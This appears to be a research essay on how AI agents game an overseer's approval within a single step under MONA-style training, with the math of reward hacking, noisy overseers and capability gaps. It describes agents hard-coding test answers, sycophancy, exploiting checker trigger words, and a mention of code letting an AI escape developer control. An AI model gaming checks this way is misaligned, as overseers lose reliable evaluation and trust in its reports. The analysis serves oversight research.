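# Gaming an overseer's approval within one step, and how it grows as the agent outstrips the overseer

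## Approval one step at a time, and the gaming it leaves in place

Single-step approval gaming is a training failure in which an AI agent takes a single action that its overseer scores highly but would reject if they understood it. The overseer may be a person, another AI model, or the two working together. The problem matters most for proposals in which the overseer scores each action by how good it looks at the time, without waiting for the outcome. Scoring this way removes the reward for long deceptive plans but still rewards a single action that looks better than it is.

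### How reinforcement learning rewards an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state (a board position, a half-written program, a customer's message), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The state then changes and the agent acts again, until the episode ends. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

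In ordinary training an action gets credit for everything that follows it. At step $i$, in state $s_i$, the algorithm looks for the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the expected sum of all later rewards up to the last step $T$, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a distant reward counts. Long plans come from this second term, because an action that earns nothing now can still be the best choice if it leads to large rewards later. The agent finds such actions by trial and error, without anyone having to think of them first.

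The usual illustration is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who saw only afterwards that it was brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that the move was harmless because the reward in Go is exactly what the designers want, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. In most work the reward only approximates what the designers want, and an agent can collect a lot of it in a way they would not want if they understood it, which is called reward hacking. If an agent that runs a company's advertising makes a strange purchase and the profit figure rises, it may have found a new strategy or a way to inflate the figure, and the overseer may be unable to find out which.

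Sequences of actions make this harder because early actions can change the conditions under which the overseer judges later ones, for instance by disabling a sensor or leading into situations no person has met before. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward, where at least two steps are necessary for that total and neither is enough alone.

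### Replacing the future with a forecast

Developers mostly handle reward hacking by patching. They notice bad behaviour and change the reward, which works for as long as they can notice. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, does without that assumption. It deletes the sum of later rewards and puts the overseer's forecast in its place, so that the agent learns to pick the action that maximizes

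$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because it includes nothing that happens after the current step. Any foresight the agent acquires comes from the overseer. In the paper's language-model experiments, a single score served as both $r^{I}$ and $r^{A}$. We can call this score approval, meaning the overseer's rating of a step, made without seeing later outcomes. A step ends when the agent receives its score or when the environment responds in a way the agent could react to.

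The overseer can put a lot of work into the forecast, such as by commissioning research or having the agent explain why its action is a good idea. Agents trained this way mostly won't learn moves like AlphaGo's move 37, because an overseer who mistakes a move for a blunder will not approve it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future agents with strongly superhuman abilities, and do not recommend MONA for today's systems.

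The main test used short programming problems written in plain English. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a problem, each pairing an input with the output that a correct program should return. A judge (an overseer that is also a language model) scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. In the second step, the agent wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, less a penalty for length. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent were scored in the same way. The only difference was that the ordinary agent's first step was also trained on the second score.

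The judge's score carried a tenth of the weight of the score for the share of tests passed. In a hypothetical example, the judge gives full marks, worth 0.1, to both ten thorough tests and ten copies of one easy test. The agent's program passes six of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the easy ones with 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, which pushes the agent towards easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so it doesn't push the agent towards either.

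After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent responded to a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then writing a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA produced better results on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

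The set-up favored the overseer, however. Gemini was already too good at such problems to show any improvement, so the researchers prompted the agent to act as a bad programmer but gave the judge no such instruction. In a reply under the blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, one of the team concluded that the overseer was "stronger" than the agent. The experiment therefore shows what happens to multi-step hacking when the overseer is stronger than the agent at each step. The judge would also have given the MONA agent full marks for ten copies of a trivial test. MONA removed the large reward for easy tests but left this small one, which the agent did not pursue.

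### What the incentive theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues back the experiment with a theorem. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from an agent's decision, through the things the decision affects, to the rewards the agent maximizes. Under the rule given in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to one of those rewards. In ordinary training, paths lead from the present action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to influence all of them. Under MONA the paths stop at the present step, so the agent still has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and present approval, but not later states or rewards.

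The agent keeps an incentive to raise its present approval, through good work or by misleading the overseer, whichever more reliably earns a high score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has reason to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

The theorem also depends on a complete diagram. Everitt and colleagues show that a diagram gets the incentives wrong if it leaves out a real causal influence, and the influence of outcomes on approval is easy to overlook. In a second task, Farquhar and colleagues had the agent summarize a loan application and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. They designed the task so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, but the agent was supposed to ignore it. MONA agents did ignore it when a judge scored the summaries. When the researchers instead based approval on a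 trial run in which a frozen model made the decision from the summary, the hacking returned because the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

Even with a complete diagram, the result is about what training rewards, which may not determine what an agent does. An agent can still carry out a harmful long plan by luck, if each step happens to look best to the overseer, or because it has picked up goals that training never rewarded.

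### The cheating that needs only one action

MONA leaves open a way to cheat in the programming task. At the second step the agent can see the tests, so it can write a program that uses a chain of if-statements to recognize each test input and return the expected answer. Such a program passes all ten tests without solving the problem, and it fails on almost every other input. Farquhar and colleagues saw their agent do this in some cases. A length penalty of 0.002 points per character discouraged it, because 200 extra characters lose 0.4 points and passing every test earns at most one point. But the penalty did not help an overseer recognize a cheat, and a shorter cheat would still have been rewarded.

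The hard-coded program is a clear example of single-step approval gaming. Whether an action counts as gaming depends on the overseer's own standard, so an action the overseer fully understands and likes is not gaming, even if it is unwise.

Honest error can look much the same from outside, since an overseer may also approve a program with a bug they missed. But that program scores well because the rest of it is sound, so training doesn't particularly reinforce the bug. The hard-coded program gets its score from a list of answers that is useless except for passing those tests, and training will reinforce this trick for as long as it works. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, if the trick scores better than its honest attempts.

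Multi-step reward hacking needs preparation. In the ordinary agent's scheme, writing easy tests helped only because a trivial program was going to follow, whereas the if-statements work against any tests. In practice, single-step gaming can grow into multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues found that, in ordinary training on the loan task, the agent first learned a trick that needed little coordination, since its slanted summaries also swayed a frozen model. It later learned a more effective trick, which worked best when the agent itself read the summary.

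Sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with its users because they give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs, is a form of single-step approval gaming. It exploits what the overseer would like to hear. An agent that isn't sycophantic could still hard-code many of its answers, which exploits what the overseer does not check.

Coding agents have since produced hard-coded answers on a much larger scale. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) let agents build whole programs against visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler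 that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it scored higher. Codex needed many steps to build the table, so this is not a single step in MONA's strict sense. But the score was for one finished product, which contained everything the overseer needed to see.

How often agents do this seems to depend on whether honest work can succeed. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, count every hard-coded test answer as reward hacking. On 145 well-posed problems, they found it in 0.7% of solutions from Codex, 2.1% from Anthropic's Claude Code and none from Google's Gemini CLI. On nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected some correct answers, the shares were 44%, 33% and 22% (four, three and two problems). That sample is tiny, though the direction is plausible. Reward hacking can also be hard to distinguish from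 honest error. In 20.7% of its solutions to the well-posed problems, Claude Code wrote a program that handled many cases properly but failed in general, for example by returning a fixed answer for all large inputs. Gabor and colleagues classed these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. All three agents ran on models from 2025, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found mixed results on whether more capable models game their rewards more often.

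### Why the one-step problem may be the better one to have

Farquhar and colleagues consider it progress to replace multi-step hacking with single-step hacking, for two reasons. First, single actions are easier to evaluate, because one action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and starts from a situation that earlier scheming has not made strange. Second, single actions do less harm. Developers can choose steps small enough to have limited effects, and an agent with no stake in later rewards has less reason to gather resources or influence. The researchers expect single-step gaming to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour.

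Both reasons depend on the size of the step. The paper's condition is that a step should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than an action that could do unacceptable damage. Sending one message may qualify, but delivering a finished operating system would not. An agent that optimizes over shorter stretches is usually less powerful. The first reason compares one action with many actions by the same agent, so it doesn't show how hard a single action becomes to judge as the agent improves. This is least certain for superhuman agents.

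A reader of the blog post asked whether such training would yield actions that look good to the judge and accomplish nothing. The reply was that a weak agent would hardly manage this. An overseer might approve a click on the wrong link while the agent books a restaurant, but would then see the mistake and approve going back. Another participant acknowledged that a sufficiently intelligent agent might confuse a human rater until approval had nothing to do with the task. The agent's explanations can show the overseer the merit of an unfamiliar action, but Farquhar and colleagues note that they can also make single-step gaming more likely.

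One follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tried MONA with a less reliable overseer. It used a small grid world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole and can cheat by blocking a camera, and it replaced the exact approval with approval learned from data. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original runs took about a million, and most configurations ran only once. Heath suspects that the agent had learned too little either to cheat or to succeed. The study does not vary the gap in capability between agent and overseer, because every learned overseer was a simple statistical classifier and no agent became capable enough to test one.

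The case for one-step approval depends on three questions that MONA's experiments do not answer. Does gaming within a single step grow as agents understand their overseers better and argue more persuasively? How much more capable than its overseer can an agent become before the overseer can no longer tell good actions from bad? And how much can we learn from today's language models about agents more capable than any human overseer?

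## What it means for approval to be informative

An overseer who judges ordinary work well can still misjudge the work an agent learns to produce. Researchers usually measure accuracy on a fixed sample of answers, but training favors whatever the overseer scores highly, including answers that score highly only because the overseer misjudged them. As the agent produces more of these, accuracy on the original sample matters less.

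Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the programs and language models that score answers during training. They concluded that a scorer's accuracy before training is a poor guide to what happens once training starts. Some language-model judges approve an answer that consists of a single colon. When researchers submitted answers like this, or stock openings with no solution after them, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% on average and GPT-4o 14.6%. A test on ordinary answers would miss this weakness, because hardly any of them are lone colons. A more capable model can also get wrong answers past a judge without being trained against it. One judge that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Few studies have tracked such errors during training, and Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them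 on the agent's own answers at the start and end of training.

Approval is informative, then, if it is higher on average for better actions among those the trained agent actually produces.

### Counting approvals

Suppose that every action is either good or bad, and that the overseer either approves it or does not. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good actions that the overseer approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad actions that they approve. If a share $g$ of the agent's actions is good, then the share of approved actions that are good is

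$$\frac{g\,\mathrm{TPR}}{g\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-g)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose an agent's actions are good 60% of the time and its overseer has a true positive rate of 0.8. Out of 100 actions, the overseer approves 48 of the 60 good ones. If the false positive rate is 0.2, the overseer also approves 8 of the 40 bad ones, so 48 of the 56 approved actions are good, or 86%. That share falls to 71% at a false positive rate of 0.5 and to 60% at 0.8, the same as for actions picked at random. At 0.8, approval carries no information, even though the overseer still approves four out of five good actions. If the false positive rate rises further, approved actions are less likely to be good than actions picked at random.

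### What training does with approval

An agent in training does not simply keep the approved actions and drop the rest. It shifts probability gradually towards actions that score well. A simple model of this multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with its approval. Write $A(a)$ for the average approval of action $a$, $V(a)$ for its true value, and $p_t(a)$ for the probability that the agent takes it after an amount $t$ of training. Then

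$$p_t(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{tA(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{tA(b)}}$$

Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

$$\frac{dp_t(a)}{dt} = p_t(a)\,\big(A(a) - \mathbb{E}_t[A]\big)$$

so an action becomes more common when its approval is above the agent's current average, and rarer when it is below. To find what happens to true value, multiply both sides by $V(a)$ and add up over all actions:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[V] = \mathbb{E}_t[AV] - \mathbb{E}_t[A]\,\mathbb{E}_t[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(A,V)$$

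The right-hand side is the covariance of approval and true value. It is positive when actions with above-average approval tend to have above-average value. True value rises while the covariance is positive and falls while it is negative. The subscript $t$ marks the point in training, because the covariance depends on what the agent is doing at that point. An overseer's approval can therefore raise true value at the start and lower it later, even if the overseer's judgement of each action stays the same.

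In the binary case, with good actions worth 1 and bad ones worth 0, the covariance is

$$g(1-g)\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$$

For the agent and overseer above, this comes to 0.144 at a false positive rate of 0.2, 0.072 at 0.5 and zero at 0.8. Training stops helping exactly when approved actions stop being better than average. The factor $g(1-g)$ affects only the speed. It is largest when half the actions are good and zero when none are, since training cannot reinforce good actions that the agent never takes.

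Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that exponential reweighting results when each update raises average approval subject to a penalty for moving away from the current agent. They derive a similar equation for GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The speed differs, but the direction again depends only on whether the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate. To test this, they trained a small language model to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the true positive rate was higher than the false positive rate and fell when it was lower.

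Their theory also predicts that a noisy overseer slows learning without changing the level the model eventually reaches. Real training runs stop before the model reaches that level. Gupta and Joshi report that when the difference was 0.3, the model in this experiment finished at about 15% or 16%, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8% under clean rewards.

### When one bad action outweighs many good ones

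Counting good and bad actions works only if all bad actions are about equally bad. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 actions are worth 1 point each, 39 are worth nothing, and one is a disaster worth −50 points. The average true value is 0.10 points per action.

The overseer approves 48 of the gains, 7 of the useless actions and the disaster. The rates are the same as before, with a true positive rate of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.2, and 86% good actions among those approved. The AUC is 0.8, which is the chance that the overseer scores a random good action above a random bad one, counting ties as half. Yet the approved actions are worth 48 − 50 = −2 points in total, or about −0.04 on average. The covariance is −0.076, so training on this approval makes the agent worse. If the overseer had rejected the disaster and approved one more useless action instead, the rates would all be the same, but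 the approved actions would be worth 0.86 points on average.

Most experiments report true and false positive rates or AUC, because they use tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. These figures are enough to judge how informative approval is on such tasks, but they can be inadequate for an agent that can do serious damage in one step. The outcome may then depend almost entirely on how the overseer scores a few rare actions that a sample of ordinary size would not include.

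### Random errors and errors an agent can exploit

Rad and colleagues assume that the overseer errs at random, so every bad action has the same chance of approval. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) contrast this with systematic error, which depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as its format or a particular word. Random errors have no such feature for the agent to learn, but a systematic error is exploitable if the agent can produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce the habit.

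The difference can decide the result even when the error rates start out the same. Imagine again an agent with 60% good actions and an overseer with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. The equations above give the following outcomes if training continues indefinitely:

| How the overseer errs | Share of good actions | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on every action | Rises from 60% to 100% | Stays at 0.2 |
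| Consistently: the same actions always pass and the same ones always fail | Rises from 60% to 86%, then stops | Rises to 1 |
| One trick, a fifth of the bad actions, always passes and other bad actions never do; good actions pass 80% of the time | Rises from 60% to 78%, then falls to 0 | Rises to 1 |

A consistent overseer ends up with an agent that takes only approved actions, in the 86% mix calculated earlier. With the trick, true value improves at first because the agent gives up the bad actions that never pass. But the trick passes every time and good work passes only 80% of the time, so the trick eventually replaces the good work too. True value starts to fall when the trick makes up 80% of the remaining bad actions, because the false positive rate then equals the true positive rate and the covariance is zero.

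Egashira and colleagues produced all three patterns in real training. They trained small language models on long sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and scored the answers with an exact checker that they had altered to make particular errors. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy rose but levelled off early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker.

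The two words led to different habits. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. The researchers found that the damage from a trigger depended on how often the model used it before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that models didn't use a trigger that worked only half the time. This fits the toy example, since a trick has to earn more reward than honest attempts to replace them.

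Another of their tests suggests that error rates don't reliably predict the outcome. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below, training plateaued. The researchers then made the checker stricter by accepting near misses on one side only. Fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but training ended up worse, apparently because the models learned to guess too high or too low.

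Wrongly rejecting good work was much less harmful. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant almost every correct answer. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Training makes wrong rejections rarer, because the agent has a reason to avoid them, but it makes wrong approvals more common. The exception is when an overseer rejects all good work in some area, because the agent then learns nothing there.

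Agents vary in how much random error they can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Reversing the rewards on half the questions, which makes the two rates equal, stopped it from learning, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower progress.

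The triggers in the arithmetic experiments were artificial, but agents also find real ones. In one study in the survey, an agent trained against a language-model judge ended up answering "Thought Process:" 94% of the time.

### Searching harder

More capable agents can search through more actions, or better ones, before choosing, so they seem likely to find more of the overseer's mistakes. Whether this makes the chosen action worse depends on how large the mistakes can get.

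Suppose that approval is a graded score, equal to true value plus an error:

$$U = V + X$$

Let true value $V$ and error $X$ be independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, and let the agent pick the action with the highest score $U$ out of $n$. On average, a share $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2)$ of the winner's score is true value. If the variances are equal, the share is one half. The highest-scoring of 10 actions has an average true value 1.09 standard deviations above the mean in that case, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average of 2.29.

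The overseer overrates the winning action by more and more, since the error grows along with the action's value. But the winning action also keeps getting better, so an overseer who fully understood it would still prefer it to an average action. The inflated score is therefore not a sign of gaming in the sense used here.

Now consider an overseer who scores 999 actions out of 1,000 perfectly. The remaining action happens to hit a flaw in their judgement, which adds somewhere between a thousand and a million points to its score. The table shows the average true value of the winner under both overseers, in standard deviations:

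| Actions searched | Moderate error on every action | Rare but huge error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The overseer with the rare flaw looks far more accurate on any ordinary sample, and does get better results from a weak search. But a search through 1,000 actions finds one that triggers the flaw 63% of the time, and a search through 10,000 almost always does. The search then picks the action with the largest error, whose true value is no better than a random action's.

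Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. If error is independent of true value and its tail falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, then raising the required score raises true value without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit. A heavy tail falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. If error has a heavy tail that is also sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the gain in true value shrinks to zero as the required score rises, because a single huge error is by far the most likely explanation of an extreme score.

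Developers often try to prevent over-optimization by penalizing the agent for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of the agent's actions before and after training. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty may not help if the errors in approval are heavy-tailed. An agent can behave as before almost all the time but very occasionally take an action whose approval far exceeds its true value. Its average approval can then be arbitrarily high, with almost no measured change in behaviour and no gain in true value. They add that training would not necessarily find such an agent.

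They also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, which are networks trained to imitate human ratings. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a direct search for high-scoring nonsense found only modest scores. These reassuring results seem to conflict with an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the conflict arises because the assumption of independence is false.

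They give an example of how this can happen. Suppose that the overseer judges very good and very bad actions perfectly, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling actions (those within one standard deviation of the average). The errors have no heavy tail and average zero at every level of true value. Even so, an action can score 10 either by being ten standard deviations better than average, or by being middling and receiving an error of about 4.5 times the errors' standard deviation. The second is vastly more common, so a very hard search for high scores ends up with a middling action.

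A more capable agent doesn't necessarily game its overseer more. Searching harder for approval is safe if the overseer's errors are moderate and unrelated to quality, but harmful if a few errors are very large or if errors concentrate on mediocre work. Capping the score, as MONA's judge did by scoring tests between 0 and 1, prevents enormous errors but not exploitable ones. The arithmetic checker could award at most 1 point, yet accuracy still collapsed because the trick earned that point more reliably than honest work did.

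### Noisy approval in MONA's grid world

Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect approval in the grid world where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. They calculated the expected reward from each position for an ideal agent, which pushes a single box into the hole, then added normally distributed noise with mean zero to get the approval. Pushing a box into the hole was worth 1 point, and in a very noisy version the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9.

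The one-step agent behaved as intended more consistently when approval was more accurate. With noisier approval, an agent had to optimize over more steps to do well, which weakens the protection against multi-step hacking. Even with a lot of noise, there was some number of steps at which the agent performed well and did not cheat. The very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval, presumably because random errors sometimes favored moves towards the camera.

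This noise is mild, with light tails and no dependence on true value, and the agent chooses among too few moves at each step for extreme errors to matter much. Farquhar and colleagues asked whether one-step approval can cope with an overseer's inaccurate forecasts. It mostly could in this small world, where the approval had no hidden flaw for a cleverer agent to discover.

### Measuring whether the truth pays

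Many oversight experiments have an agent argue for an answer and then count how often a judge reaches the right conclusion. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this is the wrong thing to count. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose a side on school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would also be right more than 90% of the time. But that judge would believe a lie just as readily, and so would give the agent no reason to be honest.

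Their alternative is the agent score difference, which compares what an agent earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for a false one:

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the agent has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6$, or about 0.29. They add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations, and a gullible judge can find both sides convincing. The fully trusting judge has a difference of zero. This is the same comparison as between true and false positive rates, but with degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

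Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, using a variant of the formula that runs from −2 to 2. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the five agents were built from stronger models, some of which had a calculator. When the judge read a single argument for one side, the setup closest to one-step approval, the difference averaged 1.23. Agents scored clearly higher for telling the truth, but the advantage was no larger than when the judge ignored the agent and the agent was rewarded for agreeing with the judge's own opinion (1.24). The difference fell to between 0.28 and 0.37 when the judge could question the agent, and rose to about 1.4 when the judge heard two agents debate.

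For single arguments, the more convincing agents also had a larger advantage from telling the truth. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five agents and one judge. The two measures are also partly correlated by definition, since both go up when the judge believes truthful arguments more strongly.

A positive difference also does not guarantee that telling the truth would remain the better strategy during training. The agents in this experiment lied because the researchers told them to. Nobody selected their lies for success with this judge, so they may be much easier to spot than the lies an agent would learn in training. An average can also hide a rare lie that works. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst scores, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might be enough for an AI system to copy itself out of its developer's control.

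## The capability gap and the point at which oversight would fail

An agent that searches harder finds more of its overseer's mistakes, so we might expect a sufficiently capable agent to always find one worth exploiting. How far ahead the agent must be depends on how we measure its lead. Researchers use "capability gap" to mean at least five different things, and an agent can be ahead of its overseer on one measure and behind on another.

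### Five kinds of gap

Model size, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a neural network, is the easiest to measure, but a larger model is not always better. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion. Gemma 2 had the higher Chatbot Arena rating, 1220 against 1207. Small models can also judge larger ones well. In *SLMJury* (2026), the strongest judges, including one with 8 billion parameters, stayed accurate on answers from a model with 32 billion.

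Chatbot Arena ratings are a common measure of general skill. People see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should win ten times for every loss. Gemma's 13-point lead means it should win only about 52% of the time.

A model's general skill may not match its skill at a particular task. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the overseer as weaker if it answers fewer questions correctly without help. But judging an answer is a different skill from producing one. *S2J* (2025) and *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models that are better at solving problems are usually better at judging answers to them. Yet *S2J* also found that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. An overseer can therefore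 match the agent at a task and still judge the agent's work poorly.

One of two otherwise identical models can have an advantage if it has more information about the case. In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and the others try to work out who it is. If copies of one model play every role, they are equal in size and skill, but only the Mafia player is told who belongs to the Mafia. An overseer can have the advantage instead, for instance if it holds an answer key. But it also has to use the key, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) shows that language-model judges often fail to follow a reference answer that contradicts what they believe.

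The last kind of gap is in time to think. Suppose one copy of a model makes ten independent attempts at a task and submits the best, while another copy makes a single attempt. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first copy wins ten times out of eleven. Odds of ten to one correspond to exactly 400 Elo points, the gain that *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives for every tenfold increase in independent attempts. The calculation assumes the model can tell which of its attempts is best.

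If Gemma now oversees Llama with an answer key, and Llama makes a hundred attempts at each problem, Llama is ahead in size and time, while Gemma is ahead in knowledge and, very slightly, in general skill. A report that oversight worked "across a large gap" would mean little here without the measure used for the gap.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

A gap in skill at the task matters less when work is easier to check than to produce. For example, an agent might have to find a round trip that visits each of twenty towns once, when only some pairs of towns have a direct road between them. There are about 60 million billion possible orders, and finding one that uses only existing roads can be very hard. To check a proposed trip, the overseer only has to confirm that it includes every town once and that its twenty roads exist.

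Computer scientists call such a trip a Hamiltonian cycle, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses it to illustrate a theorem about learning. A language model can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones by a fixed margin while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by at most a constant factor. If that chance was one in a billion and the factor is ten, it rises to at most one in a hundred million. A model that checks answers well may therefore still almost never produce a correct one.

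Long arguments can also be easier to check than to write. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a chain of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. The writer has to find the whole chain, whereas the checker can test one link at a time.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares checking and producing to recognition and recall in human memory, but cites a study of models that seemed better at producing answers than at verifying them. Another study found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, which the researchers attributed to the kind of facts tested.

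The advantage can also disappear when an agent submits a bare answer with no working. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge in this position as solving the problem again and comparing the results. In a simple version of the model, the judge finds the correct answer with probability $c$ and approves the agent's answer only if the two match. The true positive rate is then $c$. A wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. If $q$ is the chance that a mistaken judge has the agent's wrong answer, the false positive rate is $(1-c)q$, and

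$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 + c - (1-c)\,q}{2}$$

A judge that is right 60% of the time has an AUC of 0.80 if it never shares the agent's mistakes and 0.60 if it always does. If the judge is right only 40% of the time and always shares the agent's mistakes, the AUC falls to 0.40, and training on the judge's approval makes the agent worse. The agent's skill does not appear in the formula and matters only indirectly, for instance if a more capable agent gets harder problems, which lowers $c$, or can predict the judge's mistakes, which raises $q$.

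### Formal proof as the limiting case

Mathematicians can now separate checking a proof from producing it almost completely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its core program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules, so checking a proof requires no insight into why it works.

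On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines and came without a paper, because written versions took up more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Someone reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

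People could be sure that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true well before they could follow the proof, so the gap between the prover and its human readers did not affect the verdict. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that all 175,187 files passed Lean's own check, and that a second, independently written checker accepted the roughly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers, at 265 pages, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

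An agent might still exploit a bug in the checker, and Lean has had at least one bug that affected the soundness of its proofs. The communities therefore ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have soundness proofs showing that, assuming standard set theory, they never accept a false proof.

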